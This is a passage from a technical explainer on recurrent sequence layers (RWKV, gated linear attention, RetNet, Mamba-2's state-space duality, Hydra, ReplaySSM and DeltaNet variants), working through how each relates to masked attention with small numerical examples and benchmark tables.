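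The output uses the state from before the current update, so the preceding token has not yet decayed. In the three-token example, with decay factors of 0.5 and a neutral bonus of 1, the third query reads 1 from the old state (1,1) and adds 6, for an output of 7 compared with RetNet's 6.5.

With the matrix state, the total recurrent state of a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries grew from about 0.66 million numbers in version 4 to 8.65 million in version 5. *Eagle and Finch* also argues that token shift makes induction possible within a single layer, because one key can contain information about both the current and the previous token. The transformer circuit needs an earlier head to combine the two.

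Version 6, called Finch, replaces the constant w with a vector w_t that the layer computes from the current and previous tokens:

w_t = exp(−exp(d_t))

The double exponential keeps every factor between 0 and 1. The layer computes d_t by adding a small input-dependent correction to a learned vector, using two narrow matrices to limit the extra parameters. An earlier token's weight now depends on the product of all the decay factors between it and the current token, so it varies with the text in between as well as the distance. Version 6 also makes the proportions in token shift depend on the input.

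### Gated linear attention

Gated linear attention (GLA), which Yang and colleagues developed independently, uses nearly the same update as version 6, without the bonus and token shift:

S_t = diag(α_t) S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

y_t = S_t^T q_t

The vector α_t contains one decay factor, or *gate*, for each key dimension. In the three-token example, suppose the third token's gates are close to 0 in the first dimension and close to 1 in the second. The state then changes from (2,1) to nearly (6,1), so the new value replaces the old one under the same key and the unrelated value is kept. This works cleanly because each key in the example occupies a single dimension. If two keys shared dimensions, erasing one value would damage the other.

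The layer computes the gate by passing the token's vector through two narrow matrices, squashing each entry to between 0 and 1, and taking its sixteenth root. The root moves each entry closer to 1, so 0.5 becomes 0.958, and a stored value then takes 16 tokens to halve. A separate gate for every entry of the state would be more flexible, but computing it directly from the token would need an enormous matrix.

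GLA still has an attention form. If b_t is the product, entry by entry, of all gates up to token t, the weight of token s at token t is:

(q_t ⊙ b_t) · (k_s / b_s)

The ratio b_t/b_s leaves only the gates after token s. Computing it directly is numerically unstable on long texts, because b_s becomes tiny and dividing by it produces huge numbers. With constant gates of 0.958, b_s falls below 10^(−37) after 2,000 tokens, close to the lower limit of ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the text into chunks and smaller sub-chunks, using fast matrix multiplication between sub-chunks and logarithms within them.

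A single decay per head avoids most of this difficulty. It multiplies whole scores, so the same decay mask applies to all key dimensions and the query-key products remain an ordinary matrix multiplication. Mamba-2 uses a single decay per head that depends on the input.

### How much decay helps

*Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (2025) separates how a layer calculates its decay from whether one value covers all dimensions or each has its own. Yang and colleagues tested both choices with variants of a 340-million-parameter model, each trained on 7 billion tokens:

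| Decay | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
| Fixed, one per head | 16.55 |
| Input-dependent, one per head | 15.56 |
| Input-dependent, one per key dimension | 14.77 |

Most of the gain comes from having any decay at all. Sun and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a 200-million-parameter RetNet, whose perplexity rose from 26.05 to 27.86 when they removed decay. The effect may be smaller because RetNet's rotations still provided position information, whereas linear attention without decay has little besides the causal mask. Shrinking the heads, and with them the state, raised perplexity almost as much, to 27.68. A plain linear transformer had a perplexity of 40.24 in the same experiments, so decay accounts for a small part of RetNet's advantage over it.

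Peng and colleagues trained both RWKV versions on the same 1.12 trillion tokens, which allows a comparison at larger scale. At about 3 billion parameters, version 5 averaged 66.0% accuracy on English tests and version 6 averaged 67.5%. At about 1.5 billion, version 5 averaged 62.4% and version 6 averaged 62.9%. The differences are modest, and the input-dependent token shift may have contributed to them.

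### Early results and later history

The first papers on these models presented them as rivals to the transformer. Sun and colleagues trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that RetNet outperformed their transformer above about 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, RetNet's average accuracy on seven tasks, with no examples in the prompt, was 69.5%, compared with 66.1% for the transformer. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, RetNet generated text 8.4 times faster than a transformer with a KV cache.

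Peng, Alcaide and colleagues trained RWKV-4 models of up to 14 billion parameters, by far the largest dense recurrent networks at the time. Across twelve tasks, the models performed about as well as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. The team warned that the model might struggle to recall small details from long contexts, and that it was very sensitive to the order of information in a prompt. On one task, reordering the prompt raised the score from 44.2% to 74.8%.

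Yang and colleagues later trained several models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Their transformer used the components of Meta's Llama models. The last two columns give accuracy on FDA and SWDE, which test how well a model extracts specific facts from a document.

| Model | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, general tasks | FDA | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9% | 27.4% | 66.6% |
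| RetNet | 18.64 | 48.9% | 14.3% | 42.8% |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0% | 6.2% | 41.4% |
| GLA | 17.22 | 51.0% | 19.9% | 50.6% |

RetNet trailed the transformer on general language modelling, although the RetNet tested was smaller than those Sun and colleagues saw overtake transformers. GLA nearly closed that gap, but all three recurrent models remained far behind on fact extraction. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 later averaged 71.5% on English tests, against 71.1% for Llama 2 and 75.8% for Mistral, two transformers of similar size. The three were trained on different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of architecture.

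The RetNet paper was subtitled "A Successor to Transformer for Large Language Models", but RetNet did not become one. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, a review by Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), reports that transformers still dominate language tasks and that attention keeps an advantage in exact retrieval. Research on retention continued on a smaller scale. *A Survey of Retentive Network* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describes applications to language, speech and time series. A 2024 variant, Gated Retention, replaced the fixed decay with one that depends on the input.

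*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) treats RetNet as a simple case of a broader class that includes GLA and the first three generations of Mamba. The recurrences in this class differ mainly in how they set decay, rotation, writing and reading. RWKV-7 has a transition that falls outside the class.

The layers compare as follows:

| Layer | State | Decay | Normalisation | Position information |
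|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | One matrix per head | Fixed by design, one per head | Each head's output | Rotation of queries and keys, decay |
| RWKV-4 | Two running sums per channel | Learned constant, one per channel | Division by the sum of the weights | Decay, bonus, token shift |
| RWKV-5 | One 64 × 64 matrix per head | Learned constant, one per key dimension | Each head's output | Decay, bonus, token shift |
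| RWKV-6 | One 64 × 64 matrix per head | Input-dependent, one per key dimension | Each head's output | Decay, bonus, input-dependent token shift |
| GLA | One matrix per head | Input-dependent, one per key dimension | Each head's output | Decay |

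## State-space duality in Mamba-2

RetNet, gated linear attention and the later RWKV models descend from linear attention. Mamba comes from a separate line of work on state-space models, which engineers have long used to describe systems that change over time. In 2024, Dao and Gu proved that a Mamba layer with one restriction on its state transition computes the same function as linear attention with an input-dependent decay mask. They made the restricted layer the core of Mamba-2.

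### The layer in Mamba-1

A state-space model for one channel receives a number x_t at each token and keeps a state h_t, which is a list of N numbers:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t^T h_t

A_t is the transition, B_t determines how the input enters the state, and C_t determines how the layer reads the state. State-space models before Mamba kept A, B and C the same at every token, so the weight of an earlier input depended only on its distance from the current token. This makes the layer a convolution, so fast convolution methods can process a whole text at once during training.

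Fixed weights also prevent the layer from storing one token and skipping another. Gu and Dao illustrated this with a task in which a model must copy certain tokens that lie at random distances among irrelevant ones. A fixed set of weights by distance has difficulty with it because the distances keep changing. Mamba therefore computes B_t, C_t and a *step size* Δ_t from the current token. The step size sets the transition through a learned diagonal matrix A with negative entries:

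A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

When the step size is close to zero, the transition is close to one and the layer writes almost nothing, so the state barely changes. A large step size erases most of the old state and writes the new input strongly.

With selection, the weight between two tokens depends on every token in between, which rules out the convolution. Gu and Dao used a *parallel scan* instead. Two successive updates combine into one update of the same form, so a GPU can merge neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, instead of processing tokens one at a time. Their program also kept the states in the GPU's small, fast memory. However, a scan cannot use the GPU's matrix multiplication units, and the running time of this one grew in proportion to the size of the state.

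### Unrolling the recurrence into a matrix

Starting from an empty state, the first three steps give:

h_1 = B_1 x_1

h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

Multiplying each state by C_t^T gives the outputs. Every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far, so the whole layer is a matrix multiplication y = Mx, with these weights for three tokens:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
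|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | C_1^T B_1 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | C_2^T A_2 B_1 | C_2^T B_2 | 0 |
| y_3 | C_3^T A_3 A_2 B_1 | C_3^T A_3 B_2 | C_3^T B_3 |

In general, the weight of input i in output j is:

M_ji = C_j^T A_j … A_(i+1) B_i for i ≤ j, and 0 otherwise

In Mamba, the coefficients depend on the text, so each text has its own matrix, just as it has its own table of attention weights in a transformer. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a post that accompanies the paper, notes that older recurrent networks such as LSTMs have no such matrix in general, because their updates are nonlinear.

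M belongs to a known class. A lower-triangular matrix is *N-semiseparable* if every block that lies entirely on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. The rank of a block is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. To see why M has this property, take a block whose rows belong to later tokens and whose columns belong to earlier ones, the last of them token m. Each entry splits into two factors:

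M_ji = (C_j^T A_j … A_(m+1)) (A_m … A_(i+1) B_i)

The first factor depends only on the row and the second only on the column, and each is a list of N numbers. The block is therefore the product of a tall matrix with N columns and a wide matrix with N rows, so its rank is at most N. In the recurrence, the earlier inputs affect the later outputs only through the N numbers of the state at token m.

Dao and Gu show in Theorem 3.5 that running a state-space model with a state of N numbers is identical to multiplying by an N-semiseparable matrix written in this form. Earlier work in linear algebra had shown the converse, that every N-semiseparable matrix can be written in this form for some choice of A, B and C. A linear recurrence with N numbers in its state can therefore compute a causal weight table if and only if every block of the table has rank at most N.

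The theorem also means that any method for multiplying by a semiseparable matrix can be used to compute a state-space model. For T tokens and a state of size N, the full matrix has T² entries, but it can be described with about NT numbers and multiplied by a vector in about NT operations. Dao and Gu deduce that even a model with arbitrary transition matrices can run this fast after some preprocessing. That preprocessing takes a lot of computation and runs poorly on GPUs, so layers in practice still use simple transitions.

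### From a state-space model to masked attention

Now let the transition be a single number a_t times the identity matrix, so that every entry of the state fades at the same rate. Numbers can move freely within a product, and the weight becomes:

M_ji = (a_j … a_(i+1)) (C_j · B_i)

The first factor is an entry of a decay mask L. The second is a dot product between a vector from token j and a vector from token i, exactly like an attention score. Writing Q for the matrix whose rows are the C vectors, K for the B vectors and V for the inputs gives:

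y = (L ⊙ QK^T) V

This is linear attention with a decay mask and no normaliser. A head in Mamba-2 has many channels that share the same a_t, B_t and C_t. Their state vectors, placed side by side, form the matrix S_t of the familiar update S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T. The two vocabularies correspond as follows:

| State-space model | Masked attention |
|---|---|
| C_t, which reads the state | Query |
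| B_t, which writes to the state | Key |
| Input x_t | Value |
| Product of transitions | Entry of the decay mask |
| Size N of the state for one channel | Length of a query or key |

In the three-token example, let a_2 = 1 and a_3 = 0.5, so that the state keeps everything at the second token and halves at the third. The matrices, row by row, are:

| Token | Row of L | Row of QK^T | Row of M | Output |
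|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 | 7 |

The last output is 0.5×2 + 0×1 + 1×6 = 7. In the recurrence, the state after the first token is (2,0). The second token adds 1 to the second entry, giving (2,1). The third halves both entries and adds 6 to the first, giving (7, 0.5). The dot products of these states with their queries, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), are again 2, 1 and 7.

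The example also illustrates the rank condition. The block of M in rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 2 has rows (0, 1) and (0.5, 0), which are linearly independent, so its rank is 2. A linear recurrence whose state is a single number therefore could not produce these weights. The same block of L has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which are multiples of each other, so its rank is 1. Any mask made of accumulated decays has this property, including RetNet's, where a_t is constant, and the plain causal mask of linear attention, where a_t is always 1.

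Dao and Gu leave the step size, Δ_t, out of this notation. In Mamba-2, it sets both the decay, a_t = exp(Δ_t A), and how strongly the layer writes the new value. The equivalence still holds, because a program can multiply the value by Δ_t beforehand. But in a real head, the decay and the write strength cannot vary independently, as they do at the example's second token. A decay of exactly 1 would need a step size of zero, so the head would write nothing.

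The derivation also works from the attention side. Each output is a sum over earlier tokens and key dimensions, and each term is the product of a query entry, a key entry, a value and an entry of the mask L. Summing over the key dimensions first produces the attention scores. Summing over the tokens first produces the recurrent state, because multiplying by L is equivalent to repeatedly multiplying a running total by a_t and adding the new term. Dao and Gu remark that people often conflate attention as a function with attention as an algorithm. Here the function is the same in both cases, and the order of summation determines whether a program computes it as attention or as a recurrence.

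"Transformers are SSMs" uses the term *structured masked attention* for attention with any mask that permits fast multiplication. All such masks give algorithms that need less computation than ordinary attention. However, the paper proves that if such a layer is to generate text as a recurrence of bounded order, its mask must be semiseparable.

### Attention inside chunks, recurrence between them

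Linear attention, RetNet and gated linear attention already had chunked algorithms, and the matrix explains why chunking works. Dao and Gu cut M into square blocks. Blocks on the diagonal connect tokens in the same chunk and are small versions of the whole problem. Blocks below the diagonal connect different chunks, and since their rank is at most N, the program can pass their effect through a state without writing them out. The computation has four steps, shown here with the first two tokens of the example as one chunk and the third as another:

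1. The program computes masked attention within each chunk as if nothing had come before. The outputs are 2 and 1 in the first chunk and 6 in the second.
2. It computes the state that each chunk would leave if it started from an empty state. These are (2,1) and (6,0).
3. A short recurrence carries the states from chunk to chunk and applies the decay. The second chunk begins with (2,1) and ends with 0.5×(2,1) + (6,0) = (7, 0.5).
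4. Each token reads the state with which its chunk began, reduced by the decay since then. The third token reads 0.5×2 = 1, which the program adds to 6 to get 7.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 consist mostly of matrix multiplications and run on all chunks at the same time. Only step 3 connects one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, the default in the published code, its recurrence for a text of 8,192 tokens runs over 128 chunks instead of 8,192 tokens.

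Because each head has a single decay, the program can build each chunk's mask by subtracting running sums of the decays' logarithms and exponentiating the differences, which avoids the numerical instability of gated linear attention. The algorithm takes about thirty lines of PyTorch, whereas Mamba-1 needed a custom GPU kernel to run efficiently.

### What Mamba-2 gave up and gained

Mamba-1 gives every channel its own step size and every entry of that channel's state its own decay. For 64 channels with 16 state entries each, it applies 1,024 decays at every token. A Mamba-2 head with 64 channels and keys of length 64 applies the same decay to all 4,096 numbers in its state. A Mamba-1 channel can therefore let part of its state fade quickly and keep the rest, while a Mamba-2 model needs separate heads for that. Dao and Gu say the change slightly reduces expressive power but makes training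 much more efficient.

In Dao and Gu's 2024 measurements, with a state of 64 numbers per channel, the chunked algorithm ran two to eight times faster than Mamba-1's scan. The scan's running time grew in proportion to the size of the state, while the chunked algorithm could use states at least eight times the size of Mamba-1's with little slowdown. The chunked algorithm became faster than FlashAttention-2 at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. These figures are for the mixer alone. Half the layers in a transformer are feed-forward networks, which GPUs run efficiently, so they caution that a complete Mamba-2 model may train more slowly than a transformer on texts of about 2,000 tokens.

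The larger state helped with recall. Dao and Gu tested small models on a version of associative recall with many key-value pairs and several queries. Mamba-1 did poorly, while Mamba-2 did well in every setting and improved as its state grew from 16 to 64 to 256 numbers per channel. Mamba-2 was also much better at the same state size of 16, despite its simpler transition. Dao and Gu say they do not know which part of the new design is mainly responsible.

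The largest Mamba-2 model had 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The table gives its perplexity on held-out text from the Pile and its average accuracy on seven tests with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.09 | 60.2% |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 6.22 | 59.9% |
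| Transformer with a modern design, same size as Mamba-2 | 6.13 | 60.2% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 6.73 | 55.7% |

Dao and Gu also report that their model outperforms a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, but Pythia is an openly published family with an older design. The third row is the fairer comparison because Dao and Gu trained that transformer themselves on the same data in the same order. The two models performed about equally well. This result dates from 2024 and is not direct evidence about much larger models.

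### Which attention it matches

Dao and Gu limit their result to "certain flavors of attention" in a footnote, where they also say their paper's title is a homage to the 2020 linear attention paper. They later stress that the Mamba-2 layer does not generalise standard softmax attention, or any attention whose similarity function needs an infinite feature map. A trained transformer therefore cannot be turned into a Mamba-2 model just by renaming its queries, keys and values.

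Dao and Gu also tested whether making the layer more like softmax attention would improve it. In models of about 130 million parameters, they tried feature maps that other researchers had designed to imitate the exponential. The best reached a perplexity of 11.57, compared with 11.58 without a feature map, and another was worse, at 12.21. They find this unsurprising because the maps were designed for attention without a decay mask. The mask already helps concentrate weight on particular tokens and supplies position information.

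Mamba-2's heads also differ from a transformer's. By default, all the heads in a layer share one set of queries and keys instead of each having its own, while each head has its own values and decay. Dao and Gu call this *multi-value attention* and found that Mamba-1 already used it. In models with about 126 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.06 when every head had its own queries, keys and values. Sharing the keys and values but not the queries, as many transformers do to shrink their KV cache, gave 12.62.

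Two heads in a transformer layer can attend to different things, such as the previous token and an earlier mention of a name. In a Mamba-2 layer with shared queries and keys, the matrix QK^T is the same for every head, so two heads weight tokens differently only because their decay masks differ. The heads can still specialise by how long they retain information and by what their values contain.

### Parts of the block outside the duality

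The equivalence covers only the core of the layer. A Mamba-2 block first multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to obtain the values, keys, queries, step sizes and a separate vector for a gate. The remaining parts are:

- a short convolution before the core, which mixes each channel with the same channel at the few preceding tokens
- a nonlinear function after the convolution, which serves as the feature map
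- a skip connection, which adds a multiple of the current token's own input to the core's output
- a gate, which multiplies the result entry by entry by numbers computed from the current token
- a normalisation step and a final learned matrix, which return the result to the residual stream

Mamba-1 computed keys, queries and step sizes from the values after the convolution. Mamba-2 computes all four at once from the block's input, as attention does, which halves the communication needed when a model is split across GPUs. This change lowered perplexity from 11.76 to 11.66 in a small model, and adding extra normalisation lowered it further to 11.49.

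For anyone studying a trained model, the convolution is the most important item on the list because it also moves information between tokens. Like token shift in RWKV, it can put information about the preceding token into the current one before the core compares queries and keys. The matrix M does not include this movement. The gate and the normalisation act on each position separately, so they do not move information between tokens, but they change how much of the core's output reaches the residual stream. A large entry in M can therefore have little effect if the gate is nearly closed.

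### Without a causal mask

In some tasks, the whole text is available in advance, so a token can use what comes after it as well as what comes before. Softmax attention only has to drop its causal mask to allow this. A recurrence needs a second pass to fill in the zeros above the diagonal of its matrix.

DiffuMamba adds the outputs of a forward and a backward pass, but each pass includes the current token. In the three-token example with no decay, the forward pass gives 2, 1 and 8, and the backward pass gives 8, 1 and 6. Their sums are 10, 2 and 14, whereas linear attention without a mask gives 8, 1 and 8, because the sums count each token's own value twice. A trained model can adjust its keys and queries to compensate, but those vectors also determine the weights between different tokens, so the model cannot set the diagonal freely.

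Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra*, removed this constraint with a *quasiseparable* matrix. Every block strictly below or strictly above its diagonal has rank at most N, and each diagonal entry δ_t can be set freely. To multiply by the matrix, the program runs the forward recurrence and shifts its outputs one position to the right, so that each token receives only what came before it. It then does the same on the reversed text, reverses the result, and adds δ_t times the token's own value. In the example, suppose each pass reads its state with the query of the token that receives the shifted output. The forward pass then contributes 0, 0 and 2, and the backward pass contributes 6, 0 and 0. Setting every δ_t to 1 adds 2, 1 and 6, which gives the correct 8, 1 and 8.

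The class of quasiseparable matrices includes both the causal matrices of state-space models and the matrices of linear attention without a mask. Adding an ordinary forward pass and an ordinary backward pass produces only some of the matrices in this class. An attention-like matrix and a recurrent algorithm can still describe the same function without the causal mask. But the model can no longer generate text efficiently, because the backward pass cannot begin until the last token is known.

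Hwang and colleagues compared ways of making Mamba bidirectional. They trained models of about 70 million parameters to fill in hidden words, then evaluated them on GLUE, a set of English language tests. Mamba running in one direction had an average score of 77.7. Adding the outputs of two passes raised this to 80.6, joining them end to end gave 81.1, and the quasiseparable version scored 81.7. The differences between the bidirectional versions are small, though each score is an average of five runs. In a larger comparison, Hydra scored 84.3 and BERT, a bidirectional transformer with about as many parameters, scored 83.5. Hydra had 23 layers and BERT 12, because a Hydra block contains no separate feed-forward network.

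A further experiment kept the rest of the block fixed and changed only the matrix:

| Type of matrix | Weights depend on the text | Weights fixed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Quasiseparable | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Softmax attention | 78.8 | 71.9 |
| Linear attention | 78.4 | 74.9 |

Choosing between softmax attention and a recurrence changed the score by about one point here, while choosing whether the weights depended on the text changed it by between three and a half and seven. On this evidence, the two sides of the supposed boundary share the more important property, text-dependent weights, at least for small models on short texts. GLUE does not test exact recall from long contexts, where a fixed-size state is weakest.

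### Storing recent inputs instead of updating the state

During generation, the standard program for Mamba-2 reads the whole state, updates it and writes it back at every token. In June 2026, Dao's research group published *ReplaySSM*, a post describing a program that skips most of the writing. It keeps an old copy of the state, called a checkpoint, and a small buffer with the keys, values and decays of the tokens since then. With h tokens in the buffer, the output is:

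y_t = (a_1 … a_h) S_0^T q_t + the sum over buffered tokens j of (a_(j+1) … a_h) (k_j · q_t) v_j

Here S_0 is the checkpoint, and the numbering of the decays starts after it. For the first term, the program reads a recurrent state. The second term is masked attention over the buffer, which requires no new state because the program multiplies key by query before it uses the value. With the checkpoint (2,1) after the second token of the example and the third token in the buffer, the two terms are 1 and 6. When the buffer is full, the program merges its contents into the checkpoint and empties the buffer. This is the chunked algorithm applied to generation, and the outputs equal those of the ordinary recurrence apart from rounding.

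*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026), which followed in October, explains why this is worthwhile. A fixed-size state can still be large. Nemotron-3-Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, has five Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. The state of one Mamba-2 layer takes four megabytes per text, as much as the KV cache of one attention layer takes for 8,000 tokens. When the model served 256 texts at once, updating the states took more time than any other part of the computation until the texts reached about 100,000 tokens.

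With a buffer of 16 tokens, ReplaySSM roughly halved the traffic between the processor and memory. Four models that combine recurrent and attention layers generated text 1.20 to 1.47 times faster at the same batch size of 256. At a batch size of 1, they gained almost no speed because moving the state was no longer the bottleneck.

The buffer also lets the program undo tokens it has already processed. In *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, discarding those after the first mistake. A transformer deletes the corresponding entries from its KV cache. A recurrent state mixes tokens together, so the rejected ones can't be removed from it, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, saved a full copy of the state for every proposed token. ReplaySSM instead deletes the rejected tokens from its buffer. On two models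 of about 120 billion parameters, it generated text about 1.8 times as fast as vLLM's speculative decoding.

Liou and colleagues also used the checkpoint to measure how errors in a state build up. When they stored the state with four bits per number, average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by 13 points. When they ran the recurrence on a more precise copy and used the four-bit copy only to compute outputs, it fell by about 2 points. The damage was concentrated in long answers, where each rounding error could affect every later state.

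The technique is already in commercial use. Liou and colleagues report that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses it, and that vLLM and other serving programs include it. In such a system, a Mamba-2 layer keeps the keys and values of its latest tokens in a buffer, as attention does, and for most tokens it never computes the state that the equations describe. A researcher who wants to inspect or patch that state has to reconstruct it from the checkpoint and the buffer.

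## Which recurrent layers have an attention form

Mamba-2 has an exact attention form because it multiplies its state by a single number at each step. Other recurrent layers multiply the state by a separate number in each dimension, or by a full matrix. Whether they have an attention form depends on how strictly one defines attention.

On a weak definition, the output only has to be a weighted sum of the values. Any layer that is linear in its values qualifies, once the text has fixed its coefficients, because it unrolls into a matrix of weights just as Mamba-1 does. With A_t for the transition, the weight of token s at token t is:

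M_ts = q_t^T A_t … A_(s+1) k_s

These weights form the layer's *implicit attention matrix*. A strong definition also requires each weight to split into two factors, as in Mamba-2:

M_ts = (a_t … a_(s+1)) (q_t · k_s)

Here the layer computes the query from token t alone and the key from token s alone, and the mask is a product of single numbers, one from each token after s. A layer may add up several such attentions, much as a transformer layer adds up its heads. Keeping the mask separate from the query and key helps analysis because it separates how well two tokens match from how much the earlier token's influence has faded. Under the weak definition, a single weight can depend jointly on both tokens and everything between them.

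### One decay for each dimension

In gated linear attention and Mamba-1, each dimension of the state has its own decay. The transition is then a diagonal matrix, and the weight becomes a sum over the N dimensions:

M_ts = sum over n of (a_t[n] … a_(s+1)[n]) q_t[n] k_s[n]

*On Structured State-Space Duality* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that any diagonal state-space model with N state entries is a sum of N masked attentions, each with one-entry queries and keys.

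In the three-token example, suppose the first dimension halves at every step and the second never fades. The two attentions and their sum are:

| Token | Weights from dimension 1 | Weights from dimension 2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 1 | 6.5 |

If no decay is ever exactly zero, the N attentions merge into one, by the same division that gives gated linear attention its attention form. With P_t for the running products of the decays up to token t, the weight is:

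M_ts = (q_t ⊙ P_t) · (k_s / P_s)

This is linear attention with a plain causal mask. In the example, P_3 is (0.25, 1), with products taken from the first token. The third query becomes (0.25, 0), the first key stays (1, 0), and the third key becomes (4, 0). The query's dot products with these keys are 0.25 and 1, as in the table.

The decays in gated linear attention and Mamba-1 are always positive, so both layers have a merged form. But a merged query depends on every token so far, which violates the condition that each query and key comes from one token. The sum of N attentions meets that condition but requires N different masks.

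Hu and colleagues also count about 4NTd operations for a diagonal layer with d channels and T tokens, the same order as for a layer with a single decay. Mamba-2's restriction to one decay per head therefore saves running time on GPUs without reducing the order of the operation count. They note that no specialised GPU program exists for the dual form of the diagonal case.

### When one attention is not enough

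A decay of zero makes the division impossible, and some layers with such decays have no single attention form of the same width. Hu and colleagues give an exact condition for such a form to exist. Each column of the weight matrix, from the diagonal down, lists how much one token's value contributes to its own output and to each later one. A column is *new* if no linear combination of the earlier columns, over the same rows, reproduces it. A matrix has a single masked attention form with keys of length N and no zeros in the mask's factors if and only if it has at most N new columns.

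One direction holds because, among keys with N entries, at most N can be linearly independent of the keys before them. Every other key is a linear combination of earlier keys, so its column is a linear combination of their columns. If the mask contains zeros, they divide the text into blocks, and the condition applies to each block separately.

In the paper's counterexample, every token outputs its own value, and the last token also adds the first token's value. For four tokens, the rows of the matrix are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (1,0,0,1). The first three columns are new, so attention with keys of length two cannot produce this matrix. For a thousand tokens, the keys would need 999 entries.

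Yet a recurrence can do this with two numbers. One stores the first value until the end, and the other holds only the current value, so its decay factor is zero. This recurrence is diagonal, so it is a sum of two masked attentions. The counterexample shows that the two can't be merged into one masked attention of the same width. If the second number kept a millionth of its old content instead of none, they could be merged with almost the same outputs, but the merged attention's keys would grow a millionfold at every token.

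Diagonal layers therefore satisfy the strong definition if several masks are allowed. Hu and colleagues separately prove that softmax attention has no counterpart among state-space models with a finite state.

### Overwriting with the delta rule

Decay removes information by dimension, whatever the new token's key. The delta rule removes what the state holds under that key. Schlag and colleagues introduced it to linear attention in 2021, in a layer now known as *DeltaNet*. For a key of length one, the layer first reads the old value:

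v_old = S_(t−1)^T k_t

It then mixes the old value with the new one according to a *write strength* β_t, which it computes from the token and which normally lies between 0 and 1:

v_new = β_t v_t + (1 − β_t) v_old

Finally, it subtracts k_t v_old^T from the state and adds k_t v_new^T. Collecting terms gives:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

In the three-token example with full write strength, the state before the third token is (2,1). Reading the state with the third key (1,0) gives 2, which the layer replaces with 6. The state becomes (6,1) and the output is 6, compared with 8 in linear attention. The second token's value does not change.

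The delta rule can replace the value stored under a key in any direction, which the gates of gated linear attention cannot do. If the state is (2,0) and a token with key (0.6, 0.8) writes the value 5, the layer first reads 1.2 and then adds 3.8 times the key. The new state is (4.28, 3.04), and reading it with (0.6, 0.8) returns exactly 5. However, reading it with (1,0) now returns 4.28 instead of 2, because writing a value also changes older values whose keys overlap with the new key.

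Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, point out that DeltaNet can look just like linear attention. The state is a sum of terms k_s u_s^T, in which a *pseudo-value* u_s replaces the value:

u_t = β_t [v_t − the sum over earlier tokens s of (k_s · k_t) u_s]

In the example, the pseudo-values are 2, 1 and 4, and the third output is 1×2 + 0×1 + 1×4 = 6. The queries, keys and mask are those of ordinary linear attention, but the third pseudo-value already has the first token's value subtracted from it. The third token's weights on the real values are therefore (0, 0, 1), even though its query matches the first key perfectly. An analyst who looked only at the query-key products would wrongly conclude that the first token contributes to the output.

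DeltaNet was also slow to train, because each pseudo-value depends on earlier ones and the original program processed tokens one at a time. Yang and colleagues split the text into chunks and used an older result from linear algebra, the *WY representation*, to write a product of r transitions as the identity minus a sum of r outer products. This avoids storing the state at every token. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, had lower perplexity and higher accuracy on downstream tasks than Mamba and gated linear attention.

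### Combining overwriting and decay

DeltaNet changes what is stored under one key at a time, so it cannot quickly clear its state when the subject of a text changes. Mamba-2 can clear its state but fades everything equally. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two in a layer called *Gated DeltaNet*:

S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_t^T

The extra factor α_t is a single number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives DeltaNet, and a value near 0 erases the whole state. In the example, setting α_t to 0.5 with full write strength at the third token changes the state from (2, 1) to (6, 0.5).

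The paper tested models of 1.3 billion parameters on finding one item in a long text. The table gives accuracy for three kinds of item:

| Model | Passkey, 8,000 tokens | Number, 4,000 tokens | Long identifier, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 98.8% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

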